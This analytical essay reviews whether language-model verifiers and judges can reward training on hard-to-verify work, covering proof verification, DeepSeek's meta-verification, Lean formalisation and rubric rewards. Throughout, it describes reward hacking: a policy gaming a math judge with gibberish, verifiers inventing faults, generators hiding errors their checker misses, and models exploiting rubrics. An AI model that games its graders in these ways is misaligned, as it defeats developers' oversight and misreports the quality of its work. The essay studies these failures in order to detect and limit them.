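These statements leave out what scored the proofs during training. The third member, Sheryl Hsu, came closest to explaining this in Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025), where she listed "being able to grade outputs that aren't single answers" among the parts of the project that OpenAI was applying beyond mathematics.

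Press reports were more specific. The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares to launch GPT-5, but big leaps are unlikely*, which drew largely on reporting by The Information, described a "universal verifier" that automatically rates responses, even for subjective tasks such as creative writing. It also reported that OpenAI had used this verifier for the Olympiad model. The article presents the verifier as part of OpenAI's general approach, which is in slight tension with Hsu's statement that the project's work was not in GPT-5. They could both be true if OpenAI used the verifier widely but kept the project's other methods out of GPT-5.

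Akkus, in *How Confident Are You, ChatGPT?*, doubts that a universal verifier was the key. The written reasoning of OpenAI's model contains phrases such as "Good" and "Seems hard", and the model left the sixth problem unanswered instead of inventing an answer. Akkus infers that OpenAI rewarded confidence when the model was right and penalised it when the model was wrong. This is plausible, but applying that reward to proofs still requires a verifier to determine whether each proof is right. OpenAI could have taught the habit on problems with known answers, but then the explanation assumes that the habit carries over to proofs.

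### Are Olympiad proofs hard to verify?

The Olympiad result is better evidence for the optimists if Olympiad proofs are hard to verify. Brown argued that they are, because they run to several pages and take experts hours to grade, whereas answers in AIME, an American school competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A month earlier, the mathematician Terence Tao had said of training on such problems, "You can't hire enough humans to grade those," according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer and harder tasks*.

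The first commenter in the discussion thread *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* did not consider proofs a good example of a hard-to-verify task, and wanted to see either results in a domain that really was hard to verify or a convincing technical argument that the method would generalise. The Decoder also classed the Olympiad as a verifiable task, along with code and structured games.

Alexander Wei's own remarks give the sceptics some support. He told Scientific American that mathematics suits AI research because it is "fairly objective", and that readers would disagree more about poetry. Three former medallists graded each of the model's proofs and reached unanimous agreement on every score.

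The two sides seem to mean different things by "hard to verify". Proofs take experts a long time to check, as Brown says, but the experts nearly always agree in the end. If OpenAI did use a language-model judge, its success suggests that a model can stand in for expert graders when the work is objectively right or wrong. Grading proofs goes well beyond matching answers to a key, and the same approach might extend to other work on which experts agree after a few hours' reading, such as finding errors in a technical report.

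Five correct proofs are much weaker evidence about research proposals than about mathematics, because two good reviewers may want different things from a proposal. Proofs also break down into steps that either follow or don't. A training method could depend on this structure without its developers realising until they tried it on something like essays. Brown's claim that the techniques are general may be right, but the proofs can't establish it.

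### Inheritance and exploitation

The main objection to the optimist's argument has two parts. The first, *inheritance*, is that a verifier built from the same data and by the same methods as the policy will tend to miss what the policy misses. The second, *exploitation*, is that even a good verifier makes some errors, and training a policy against it effectively searches for them. Akkus combines the two, writing that verifiers, like the models they judge, are imperfect and that this makes reward hacking possible, but either problem can occur without the other.

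As an example of inheritance, suppose web pages often repeat a mistaken rule about when a statistical test is valid, and both the policy and the verifier learned the rule from them. The policy writes proposals that follow the rule, and the verifier accepts them. If every proposal in a group contains the mistake, the verifier's error cancels out and the update doesn't correct the policy. If one proposal avoids the mistake and the verifier marks it down for breaking the rule, training makes the correct version rarer.

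A verifier can inherit a generator's weaknesses to varying degrees. A model can provably learn to verify without learning to generate, so weaknesses in writing needn't become weaknesses in judging. Developers can also give the verifier a rubric, search tools or more time. These help most with errors the verifier could detect with a careful check, and less when its standard for a good proposal is wrong.

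In October 2025, Karpathy told Patel about a training run in which a policy exploited the language-model judge that graded its solutions to mathematics problems. The reward suddenly jumped to a perfect score because the judge gave 100% to solutions that began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh", a string absent from the judge's training data.

The obvious remedy is to add the string to the judge's training data with a score of zero. Karpathy worries that the new judge will have its own adversarial examples, although he allows that they may get harder to find with each round. He guessed that one could train against a language-model judge for 10 or 20 steps, but not for 100 or 1,000. These are rough figures from a conversation, and judges that reason at length may behave differently. In August 2024, in remarks that Willison quotes, he had made a similar complaint about reward models trained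 on human preferences. He called them "just a vibe check" and said that policies soon learn to game them.

Karpathy's example involves exploitation but apparently not inheritance. The policy's solutions did not start out full of "dhdhdhdh", and nothing suggests the judge accepted the string because of a misconception the two models shared. A judge built from entirely different data would probably have had other weaknesses for the policy to find. Inheritance can also occur without exploitation. If a company uses a verifier once, to screen finished reports, it isn't training anything against the verifier, but any misconceptions the verifier shares with the reports' author will still get through.

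Inheritance and exploitation also have different remedies. A judge from another developer may share fewer of the policy's mistakes, but the policy can still learn to exploit that judge's errors. Stopping training early limits exploitation but doesn't correct mistakes that both models made from the start.

### What evidence would settle it

Researchers can use expert grades on a fixed set of outputs to test whether judging is easier than producing, whether computation helps, whether judging skill carries over and whether two models share errors. Testing mutual improvement or exploitation requires training a policy. For mutual improvement, *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) provides a useful comparison between a model that learns from its own feedback and one that learns from correct labels. On judgment-heavy tasks, expert grades would have to replace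 the correct labels.

| Claim | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Judging is easier than producing | Experts prefer the outputs a model selects to its average output | Experts rate its selections no higher than random ones |
| More computation buys accuracy | Longer reasoning lowers the false-positive rate without rejecting more good work | Verdicts become more consistent but no more accurate |
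| Judging skill carries over | Training on tasks with known answers improves verdicts on essays or proposals | Improvement stops at tasks that resemble the training tasks |
| Verifier and policy improve each other | Expert ratings keep rising over several rounds without new labels | The verifier's scores rise while expert ratings level off |
| Inheritance | A verifier misses its own model family's errors more often than equally subtle errors from other models | It misses both equally often |
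| Exploitation | The false-positive rate rises as a policy trains against the verifier | The rate stays low through long training |

Experts are expensive, so researchers often use a stronger language model instead. That model may share the blind spots the test is meant to detect, which would make inheritance look less serious than it is.

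## What did it take to check mathematical proofs without a reference answer?

OpenAI's researchers did not explain what scored their Olympiad model's proofs during training. In November 2025, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek published a detailed method for a similar model in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025). The company trained a verifier to grade proofs in prose, then trained a generator (the policy) to write proofs that the verifier would score highly. The verifier sees the problem and the proof but no reference solution.

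This is a strong case for the optimists, whether or not Olympiad proofs count as hard to verify. But the method needed human grades to start with and relied on features of proofs that essays and research proposals mostly lack.

### Training the verifier

Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 problems that ask for a proof from Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote the proofs, revising them over several rounds because its first attempts were short and full of errors. Mathematical experts then scored a random sample. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a proof with sound overall logic but minor errors or missing details got 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or a critical gap got 0. (The figure of 17,503 counts problems, and Shao and colleagues don't say how many proofs the experts scored.)

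The verifier reads a problem and a proof, lists any faults, and then gives the proof a score *s′*. Its reward is 1 − |*s′* − *s*|, where *s* is the experts' score, or 0 if its output doesn't follow the required format. For example, if the experts gave a proof 0, the verifier's reward is 1 for a score of 0, 0.5 for a score of 0.5, and 0 for a score of 1.

This reward doesn't especially discourage false positives. Suppose the chances that experts gave a proof 0, 0.5 and 1 are *a*, *b* and *c*. A score of 1 then earns *c* + *b*/2 on average, while a score of 0.5 earns 1/2 + *b*/2. The verifier therefore maximizes its average reward by giving full marks whenever *c* is above one half, so it should pass a proof with a 55% chance of being right. A stricter standard requires other means, such as running the verifier many times.

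A worse problem is that the reward depends only on the score, so the verifier can report nonexistent faults and still earn full reward. Suppose a proof divides by a quantity that might be zero, and the experts scored it 0. The verifier misses the possible division by zero, wrongly reports that an induction has no base case, and also scores the proof 0. It earns the maximum reward of 1, and training makes this kind of analysis more likely. Judges that compare two responses have the same weakness, since they can reach the right verdict through an unreliable critique.

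A fault that the verifier invents matters more than it would in a simple grader, because the generator later uses the verifier's analyses to revise its proofs. The generator might change a valid induction step in response and leave a real error, such as a division by zero, uncorrected.

Shao and colleagues addressed this with *meta-verification*, a second check on whether the reported faults exist and whether they justify the score. Experts graded a set of the verifier's analyses, again with 0, 0.5 or 1, and Shao and colleagues trained a meta-verifier to predict these grades. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score. In the example above, a meta-verifier that finds the base case reported as missing can give the analysis 0, which reduces the verifier's reward from 1 to 0.

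On held-out proofs, the average quality score of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier scored the proofs as accurately as before. The meta-verifier assigned these quality scores, and the verifier had just been trained to raise them, so some of the rise could come from unsound analyses that the meta-verifier rated highly. Fresh expert grades for the analyses would have shown how much.

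Meta-verification is also limited mainly to catching faults that the verifier wrongly reports in a good proof. If the verifier finds nothing wrong with a bad proof, there is no reported fault to check.

### Rewarding the generator for honesty

When asked to write a proof and then assess it, the generator tended to rate the proof as correct even if the verifier easily found flaws. It could use the verifier's criticism to improve a proof, but it didn't check its own work as strictly as the verifier did. Shao and colleagues therefore trained it to follow each proof with a self-assessment in the same format as the verifier's analyses, and rewarded both the proof and the self-assessment.

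Let *s* now be the verifier's score for the proof, *s′* the score the generator gives itself, and *m* the meta-verification score for the self-assessment. If the format is right, the reward is

0.76 × *s* + 0.24 × (1 − |*s′* − *s*|) × *m*.

If the format is wrong, the reward is zero. The table shows four cases, assuming that meta-verification gives an honest self-assessment full marks (*m* = 1).

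| Proof | Self-assessment | Calculation | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Honest: describes the faults and gives 0 | 0.76 × 0 + 0.24 × 1 | 0.24 |
| Wrong | Calls the proof perfect and gives 1 | 0.76 × 0 + 0.24 × 0 | 0 |
| Right | Honest: gives 1 | 0.76 × 1 + 0.24 × 1 | 1 |
| Right | Calls the proof wrong and gives 0 | 0.76 × 1 + 0.24 × 0 | 0.76 |

The generator gets some reward for reporting that its proof failed, but far more for a correct proof, so it gains nothing by writing bad proofs on purpose and reporting their faults. Its best strategy is to find and fix faults before it finishes, which can raise the reward from 0.24 to 1.

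The self-assessment also lets the generator learn from problems it can't solve, though all it learns from them is to be honest about its proofs' faults. DeepSeek trained with GRPO, which compares attempts at the same problem, so if all eight attempts fail, the proof scores alone provide no training signal. But if four of the eight honestly describe their faults, those four earn 0.24 and the others earn 0. The average and standard deviation are both 0.12, so the honest attempts get a value of +1 and the others get −1.

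However, "right" and "wrong" in the table are the verifier's verdicts. If the verifier gives a wrong proof a score of 1, the generator earns the full reward of 1 for calling the proof perfect. It earns at most 0.88 for pointing out the missed error and scoring the proof 0.5, and only 0.76 for scoring it 0. The generator therefore learns to report only the errors that the verifier can detect.

### Replacing the human labels

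As the generator improved, its errors became subtler, and the verifier needed newly graded proofs to keep up with it. Grading these by hand took longer and longer. Shao and colleagues noticed that several analyses of the same proof were more likely to catch a real fault than one, and that checking a reported fault is easier than finding it. They used this to label proofs automatically:

1. The verifier writes *n* independent analyses of a proof.
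2. For each analysis that reports faults, the model runs *m* meta-verifications. The analysis counts as valid if most of them confirm the faults.
3. If at least *k* of the analyses that gave the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score. If no analysis reports a fault that survives checking, the proof gets 1. In any other case, the developers discard the proof or send it to an expert.

For example, a proof might get eight analyses, with two valid ones required. Five find nothing wrong, one gives 0.5 and two give 0. If meta-verification confirms both analyses that gave 0, the proof gets 0, even though most analyses found nothing wrong. If it confirms only one of them, the proof goes to an expert or is dropped. If it rejects all three analyses that found problems, the proof gets 1.

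Letting a minority decide makes much better use of repeated analyses than a majority vote does. Suppose a single analysis has a 20% chance of catching a certain error. The chance that at least one of sixteen catches it is 1 − 0.8¹⁶, or about 97%, while a majority of the sixteen would almost never catch it. Letting a minority decide would normally cause many false alarms, but meta-verification keeps these down.

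This procedure replaced human labels entirely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels aligned well with experts' judgments in quality checks, but they give no rate of agreement.

The procedure can't catch a fault that the verifier never reports. The flawed proof then gets a label of 1, and training the next version of the verifier on that label reinforces its tendency to accept such proofs. Blind spots would also pass easily from one model to the next, because each round's generator starts as a copy of the newly trained verifier, and from the second round on, the verifier starts from a model that can both generate and verify proofs.

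### What the experts graded

Some of the published results come from human graders and others from DeepSeek's own verifier, and they deserve different amounts of trust.

Experts graded the model's best proofs from three competitions. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), it solved five of the six problems. At the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, it solved four of six and earned partial credit on another. On the 2024 Putnam, an American competition for undergraduates, it solved eleven of twelve problems completely and the other with minor errors. It scored 118 out of 120, and the best human contestant scored 90. Experts also graded its work on IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 Olympiad-style problems. It did better than Google DeepMind's gold-medal model on the basic half and was competitive with it on the advanced half. All three contests predate the model, so published solutions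 might have been in its training data.

DeepSeek's verifier graded the rest. On 91 in-house problems, it scored the generator's proofs above those of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in every branch of mathematics tested. Its scores for proofs of problems shortlisted for the 2024 IMO also rose as the generator revised them up to seven times. But DeepSeek had trained only its own generator to score well with this verifier. A generator that had only learned what the verifier scores highly would show the same lead and improvement.

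The competition results are better evidence than they may seem, because the model's search for proofs also tested the verifier hard. For each problem, the model wrote 64 proofs and analysed each one 64 times. It then took the 64 highest-scoring proofs, paired each with eight analyses, and wrote a revised proof for every pair. It repeated this for up to sixteen rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks. Such a search is also good at finding bad proofs that the verifier accepts. Yet every problem that the experts marked as fully solved had a proof that passed all 64 checks, and on the others the generator could usually identify the real errors. The verifier seems to have stayed reliable under heavy optimisation, at least on these 24 problems and in a field where its standards match those of experts.

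### Why proofs allowed this

Two experts who mark a proof simply right or wrong agree about nine times in ten. They agree less when the scale is finer. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, had two experts grade 48 solutions to problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, into which the researchers had inserted errors. On the usual scale from 0 to 7, the experts gave the same grade 58% of the time and came within one point of each other 85% of the time. Their quadratic weighted kappa was 0.76. (This version of kappa penalises the square of the difference, so a four-point disagreement counts sixteen times as much as a one-point disagreement.)

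The experts nearly always agree on roughly how good a proof is, but they often disagree on the exact number of points. DeepSeek's scale has only three levels, which probably avoided many of these small disagreements.

A reader can also point to where a proof fails, and meta-verification depends on this. If an analysis claims that step 7 divides by zero, an expert or another model can check step 7. But a reviewer who objects that a research proposal asks an unimportant question hasn't identified a line that someone else can check.

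Before any labels were automated, experts scored proofs to train the verifier and then scored analyses to train the meta-verifier. The automatic labels extended a standard that experts had already taught the model and that most other experts would accept. Experts have no such shared standard for research proposals.

### Later verifiers for prose proofs

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* that strong and weak verifiers differ mainly in how well they detect errors. Nearly all the models they tested accepted correct proofs at about the same rate, but the share of wrong proofs they rejected varied widely. To catch more errors, they tried rejecting a proof if any of several checks found a flaw. Their best version checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops as soon as it finds an error.

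In a test on 1,000 proofs graded by human experts, OpenAI's small model GPT-5-mini checked each proof up to seven times. The share of wrong proofs accepted fell from about 34% to 18%, but the share of correct proofs accepted also fell, from 92% to 85%. Majority voting over repeated checks, by contrast, made almost no difference, as one would expect if most checks miss the same error.

Huang, Tang and colleagues then reviewed cases where the verifier had rejected a proof that the experts had passed. Of twenty such rejections by GPT-5, nine identified a critical error that the experts had missed, nine raised minor points, and two made no sense. Eight of ten rejections by Gemini 3 Pro identified a critical error, but eighteen of twenty by a smaller model, Qwen3-30B, made no sense. For the strongest models, then, disagreement with expert grades is no longer a reliable sign of a mistake. A mathematician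 can settle such a dispute by reading the step in question, but essay graders have no equivalent check.

The same approach helped with solving problems. On the 2025 IMO, Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 of 42 points when it answered directly, 17 when it revised its proofs using twelve repeated checks of the whole proof, and 22 when it used the progressively finer checks. The finer checks used about a quarter fewer tokens than the repeated ones, but both methods used at least seven times as many as answering directly.

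Awarding partial credit remains harder. Ospanov and colleagues found that no model reached a kappa of 0.70 with the experts in ordinary grading, even with a reference solution and a marking scheme. Without the solution and scheme, the best model reached 0.53. They attribute the drop to the model having to solve the problem before grading. But a marking scheme also contains conventions, such as how many points a partial result is worth, that a model can't work out from the mathematics. A model could therefore score low on this test and still be able to tell right proofs from wrong ones. The test was also small and didn't include the strongest models of late 2026.

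Cost is a further obstacle. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) examines the quality of proofs beyond their correctness, and the original plan was for language models to check correctness too. The paper reports that frontier models were accurate enough but too expensive for a benchmark of that size, while the cheaper models tested were either too inaccurate or favoured certain models' proofs. Developers training a policy would face the same choice between expensive and unreliable checkers for every proof in every round of training.

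Work on verifiers is also moving from competition problems to research papers. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) tests whether a verifier can locate known errors in mathematics papers, and its method does better than the baseline. A language model grades the verifier, giving credit when it names a passage within the faulty theorem or its proof. A verifier could therefore get credit even if it misidentifies the error in that passage.

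### Borrowing labels from Lean

Expert labels are scarce, and formal proof may offer a substitute. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) had Claude models prove about 17,800 theorems, writing every step both in ordinary prose and in the formal language Lean. Lean checked the formal steps. The researchers labelled every step before the first failure "correct", and the failed step and all later ones "incorrect". A formal step can also fail because of its syntax when the mathematics is fine, so a second model call sorted the failures and tried to repair the syntax errors. This produced 10,634 labelled proofs without human grading.

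The labels are unreliable. Claude Opus 5 reviewed 60 flagged steps from the two largest classes of mathematical error and judged 26 sound. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues accept that most of these 26 were correct and had failed for purely formal reasons.

Even so, the labels worked better than human labels from a different source. Training a 4-billion-parameter verifier on the prose and its labels, without the Lean code, raised its balanced accuracy from 53.8% to 66.4% on IMO-GradingBench, a set of proofs graded by experts. (Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on right and wrong proofs, so guessing gives 50%.) Training the same model instead on PRM800K, a large set of human labels for the steps of short mathematics solutions, raised balanced accuracy to only 57.0%. Some of the difference may come from training on proofs instead of short solutions. Training the model to solve problems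 raised its accuracy as a solver from 30.0% to 47.5% but slightly lowered its accuracy as a verifier.

The trained verifier was only modestly better than chance at selecting correct proofs. When it chose one proof from sixteen, it picked a correct one 35.9% of the time, compared with 32.4% for a random choice. Claude Fable 5.1, with no special training, reached a balanced accuracy of 85.4% on the same benchmark.

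Four commercial models, including Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were also tested on a new benchmark of 200 proofs with labels from Lean. All four models' labels differed from the benchmark's on the same 26 proofs. If these differences had occurred independently, at the rate observed for each model, the expected number shared by all four would have been less than one. The models may have blind spots in common, but the benchmark's labels are noisy, so some of the 26 may be proofs that the benchmark labelled incorrectly.

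### Formal proof as an outside check

When a proof is written entirely in Lean, nobody needs to rely on a language model's verdict. Lean's *kernel*, the part that checks proofs, applies fixed rules of logic to every step. It wasn't trained on the same web pages as the policy, and persuasive writing doesn't affect it.

Until recently, checking proofs by computer was seldom practical for serious mathematics, because translating a proof into Lean could take experts years. In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of Claude agents wrote its 13 million lines of Lean, including 29,500 intermediate theorems, in 11 days with only occasional instructions from a researcher. By contrast, when Andrew Wiles presented his proof in 1993, several mathematicians worked on checking it for two months before a question from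 one of them exposed a critical gap.

In October 2026, the company Axiom Math did the same for the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof takes up about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles, according to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026). Axiom's agents turned it into 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. Most of the problems they found in the published arguments were minor, such as misprints and omitted conditions, but 34 were noteworthy. The largest concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, say they took another route around the faulty argument.

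The formal statement can still be wrong in ways that are easy to miss. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who leads a separate project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, gives a simple example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). A two-line version of the theorem states that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for natural numbers when *n* is at least 3. This is false in Lean, which counts zero as a natural number, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

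Anthropic avoided this by using a program to confirm that its statement matched the one in Mathlib, Lean's main library, which human experts check. Other statements are harder to check. The classification theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard hadn't yet met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups. He thinks the best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof works. He also notes that OpenAI released 290 results with Lean code, and that for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, although OpenAI never claimed that it did.

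Checking a statement is still much less work than checking a proof. Formal proof therefore gives the developers of a prose verifier independent evidence about which proofs are right, which they would otherwise have to pay experts for. They could sample the proofs the verifier accepted during training, have a model translate them into Lean, and count how many pass Lean's check. A rising failure rate would be a good reason to look for reward hacking, although a failed translation wouldn't show that a proof was wrong.

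Essays and research proposals have no equivalent of the kernel. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues suggest that their approach could extend to other open-ended work if an exact checker, such as a test suite for code or a simulator for science, can verify parts of it. This might allow the statistics in a research proposal to be checked, but not whether the question is worth asking.

### Correctness and understanding

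Even in mathematics, people may want more than a correct proof. In September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medal winners published a declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, which calls solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of understanding. In the past, solving a famous problem usually produced new ideas, which mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying until students could learn them. The medallists fear that producing true-or-false results ever faster could damage this process.

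The rubric for DeepSeek's verifier rewards steps that are correct and clearly justified, so a long calculation that teaches the reader nothing could get full marks. Anthropic says that a formal proof should not replace an explanation that people can follow. Assessing how much a proof explains is a judgment-heavy task that neither Lean nor a verifier trained to find errors performs.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, agrees with the medallists that the value of mathematics lies in understanding. But in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), he argues that what counts as understanding has changed before, such as when mathematicians began to accept proofs that relied on computers or were too long for any one person to absorb. He expects AI to change it again. If he is right, a judge trained on today's opinions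 about which proofs are illuminating would gradually go out of date.

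## Does judging skill carry over to open-ended tasks?

DeepSeek's verifier learned to grade proofs from experts' grades of other proofs. For essays, advice and conversation, which have no known answers, developers would like to use a judge trained instead on tasks that do. A clean test would take two copies of a judge, train one further on only mathematics and code, and compare how well each agrees with expert readers of essays. It would then train one policy against each copy and ask people to compare the policies' essays without knowing which policy wrote which. Several companies have built systems that rely on this idea or something close to it, but they have published only parts of such a test.

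### Kimi K2's self-critique reward

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released the language model Kimi K2 in July 2025. Its technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), describes reinforcement learning on tasks with verifiable rewards, such as mathematics, logic puzzles and code, combined with tasks that depend on people's preferences, such as creative writing. On the preference tasks, K2 judges its own outputs:

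1. Before reinforcement learning starts, Moonshot trains K2 to act as a critic, using a mixture of public and in-house preference data.
2. K2 writes several responses to a prompt.
3. Acting as the critic, K2 compares the responses in pairs against a set of rubrics and ranks them. The ranking supplies the reward.
4. K2 also attempts tasks with verifiable rewards, and Moonshot uses these attempts to keep updating the critic.

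The core rubrics cover clarity and relevance, natural conversation, and an objective tone without flattery. To limit reward hacking, Moonshot used two "prescriptive" rubrics to ban opening with a compliment to the user and explaining why the response is good, since either might mislead a critic. Its data team also wrote rubrics for particular kinds of prompt.

Judging skill is supposed to carry over to open-ended tasks in step 4. The report doesn't specify how the critic is updated, but a natural version would reward it for ranking attempts the program accepted above those it rejected. Moonshot describes the update as transfer learning that "grounds its more subjective judgments in verifiable data", and credits the whole method with improvements in creative writing, among other things.

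Moonshot asserts this but published no comparison with a version of K2 whose critic stayed fixed, and no measure of how well the critic agreed with people before and after the updates. It did run similar comparisons for other parts of the project, such as training two small models with and without a fix to the training algorithm, and testing three ways of reusing the same text. The preference data that first trained the critic, or the rubrics, may have influenced K2's writing more than anything the critic learned from mathematics.

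K2 seems to write well. On the creative writing prompts of Arena-Hard v2, a benchmark where a language model compares each response with a baseline model's, K2 won 85.0% of the time, compared with 72.8% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 68.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. K2 also ranked fifth overall and first among open models on the LMSYS Arena, based on over 3,000 votes from users who chose between responses without knowing which models wrote them. The votes are good evidence that K2 is a good model but little evidence about its critic, because K2 differs from its rivals in almost every other way too.

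Moonshot also admits that the rubrics may favour responses that sound confident, even on ambiguous or subjective questions. The rubrics penalise hedging such as "I might be wrong" and reward a single clear recommendation. It is hard to see how the updates from verifiable tasks would correct this, because learning to recognise correct integrals doesn't teach a critic when a hedged answer is right. If a user asks whether to leave a steady job to start a business, for example, a good answer might be that it depends on several things they haven't mentioned.

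### A judge trained on mathematics

*RLLM*, by Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues, provides much more detail about what a trained judge contributes. The researchers had a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, answer mathematics problems 16 times each, and had a much larger model label the answers as right or wrong. They then trained a 32-billion-parameter judge on 18,774 of these examples, using the same method as Meta's J1 judges. Its accuracy on held-out answers rose from 70% to 81%.

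The small model then trained as the policy on 3,000 problems without reference answers, using the judge's scores as its reward. Its average score on five mathematics competitions rose from 35.2% to 43.4%. The score rose to 41.9% with the same 32-billion-parameter judge before its special training, and to 36.1% with the best reward model that outputs only a number. The policy also improved on physics problems, from 15.6% to 18.8%, although it had trained only on mathematics. The competitions have known numerical answers, and OpenAI's o3 checked the final answers in physics, so these gains are probably real.

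For open-ended instructions, however, Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues used an ordinary copy of Qwen3-1.7B as the judge instead of the one they had trained on mathematics. The caption of their summary chart suggests that they used the trained judge, but the detailed results and the text describe the ordinary one. The policy trained on 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations, with the judge comparing its responses in pairs. Its win rate rose from 39.2% to 49.2% on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following graded by GPT-4o, and from 6.9% to 14.7% on Arena-Hard's creative writing prompts, graded by GPT-4.1. Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues expect that training the judge would help here too, but they leave this to future work.

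Another of their experiments gives some reason to doubt that judging skill carries over well. They trained two more 32-billion-parameter judges, one on mathematics answers from a weaker Llama model and the other on answers from the stronger Qwen3-8B. Both judges got better at judging the kind of answers they had trained on, but training Qwen3-1.7B with them didn't produce a better policy. If judging skill carries over poorly from one model's mathematics to another's, it may well carry over even less from mathematics to essays. The size of the judge also mattered, as the same training barely changed the accuracy of a 1.7-billion-parameter judge (56.6% to 56.9%).

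Most other judges that do well on both kinds of task were trained on both. For example, *S2J* (2025) describes a judge trained on mathematics, factual questions and people's preferences between responses, so a good score on a preference benchmark doesn't show that the mathematics helped. The J1 judges were also trained on both kinds of data, and the larger one improved mainly on pairs with a correct answer.

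The evidence is somewhat clearer for writing than for judging. In *From RLVR to RLSVR*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-4B on mathematics, summarisation or creative writing, and had GPT-4o compare each copy with the original model on tasks that copy hadn't been trained on. The copy trained on summaries won 59.1% of the creative writing comparisons, but the one trained on mathematics won only 40.9%. Training on mathematics therefore seems to have made the model slightly worse at creative writing. The researchers didn't test whether it became a better judge of writing.

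### Giving the judge criteria

Developers can write down the standards a judge should apply, rather than hope it has learned good ones elsewhere. *Rubrics as Rewards*, by Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, uses separate criteria for each prompt in medicine and science, and a judge scores each response by how well it meets them. In a common alternative, the judge gives the response a single overall score on a scale. Compared with policies trained that way, policies trained with the best version of the rubric reward scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, a set of health conversations, and up to 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

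These are relative gains, so a 31% gain would raise a score of 30 to about 39. GPQA-Diamond is multiple choice and graded with an answer key, while on HealthBench a language model checks responses against criteria that physicians wrote. Training on written criteria prepares a policy for this kind of test, which could explain part of the larger gain. But because physicians chose the criteria, the policy at least improved at including things that doctors consider important. Gunjal and colleagues also found that rubrics brought smaller judges closer to people's preferences, which makes sense if a rubric supplies some of the reasoning that a larger judge could produce without one.

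Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, used rubrics on a larger scale, collecting over 10,000 written by people, language models or both. They used these rubrics to train Rubicon, a 30-billion-parameter model, on about 5,000 examples. Its average score on seven benchmarks rose by 5.2 points.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Before | After | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
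| Creative Writing v3 | Stories | 77.8 | 81.9 | Language model |
| WritingBench | Many kinds of writing | 75.7 | 80.1 | Language model |
| EQ-Bench3 | Emotional intelligence | 73.4 | 79.6 | Language model |
| Judgemark v2 | Scoring other models' stories | 56.2 | 69.2 | Program |
| IFEval | Following explicit instructions | 83.6 | 81.7 | Program |
| Collie | Writing under constraints | 35.8 | 40.3 | Program |
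| IFScale | Following many instructions at once | 54.7 | 60.8 | Program |

Without Judgemark, the average gain falls to 3.9 points. Judgemark is the most interesting result for carry-over because it measures how well a model judges fiction. But Rubicon's training included creative tasks, so the result doesn't show that practice on checkable tasks caused the gain. The average gain was 4.9 points on the three benchmarks where a language model graded the responses, and 2.9 points on the three where a program checked instructions or constraints.

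When Huang, Zhuang and colleagues trained a model on strict instructions and creative tasks together, overall performance often fell, so they trained on the strict tasks first. The model also quickly learned to exploit particular criteria. They examined outputs with suspiciously high rewards, identified recurring tricks, and wrote another rubric to penalise them. This allowed them to train for longer, though it works only for tricks that someone notices.

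One of their examples shows how much a rubric's wording matters. To make the model sound less like an AI, they wrote a rubric for plain, understated narrative that counts any hint of artificiality as a significant failure. Asked when it had felt most alive, the trained model described a moment on a mountain. This is a good response if the user wanted a story, but a rubric about style can't be used to tell a story from a false claim about the model's own life.

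### Checklists on tasks with a hidden answer key

An experiment can avoid the grading problem by using tasks that a program can check and hiding the program from the judge. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) trained a model from Cohere on prompts with explicit requirements. A language model turned each prompt into a checklist, a judge answered yes or no to each item, and the reward was based on the share of items satisfied. For example, if a prompt asks for exactly three bullet points about Paris without the word "travel", a response that includes the word but gets the rest right might earn two-thirds of the reward. A program then measured how well the trained model followed instructions on the IFEval benchmark.

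The score, which a program graded, rose from 73.9% to 84.2% with a 20-billion-parameter judge and to 85.0% with a 120-billion-parameter one. When Dash and colleagues used the program as the reward, the score reached 88.9%, so the larger judge delivered about three-quarters of the gain from a perfect checker. Because a program graded all of these results, they are the most trustworthy gains of any system here that used a language model as its judge.

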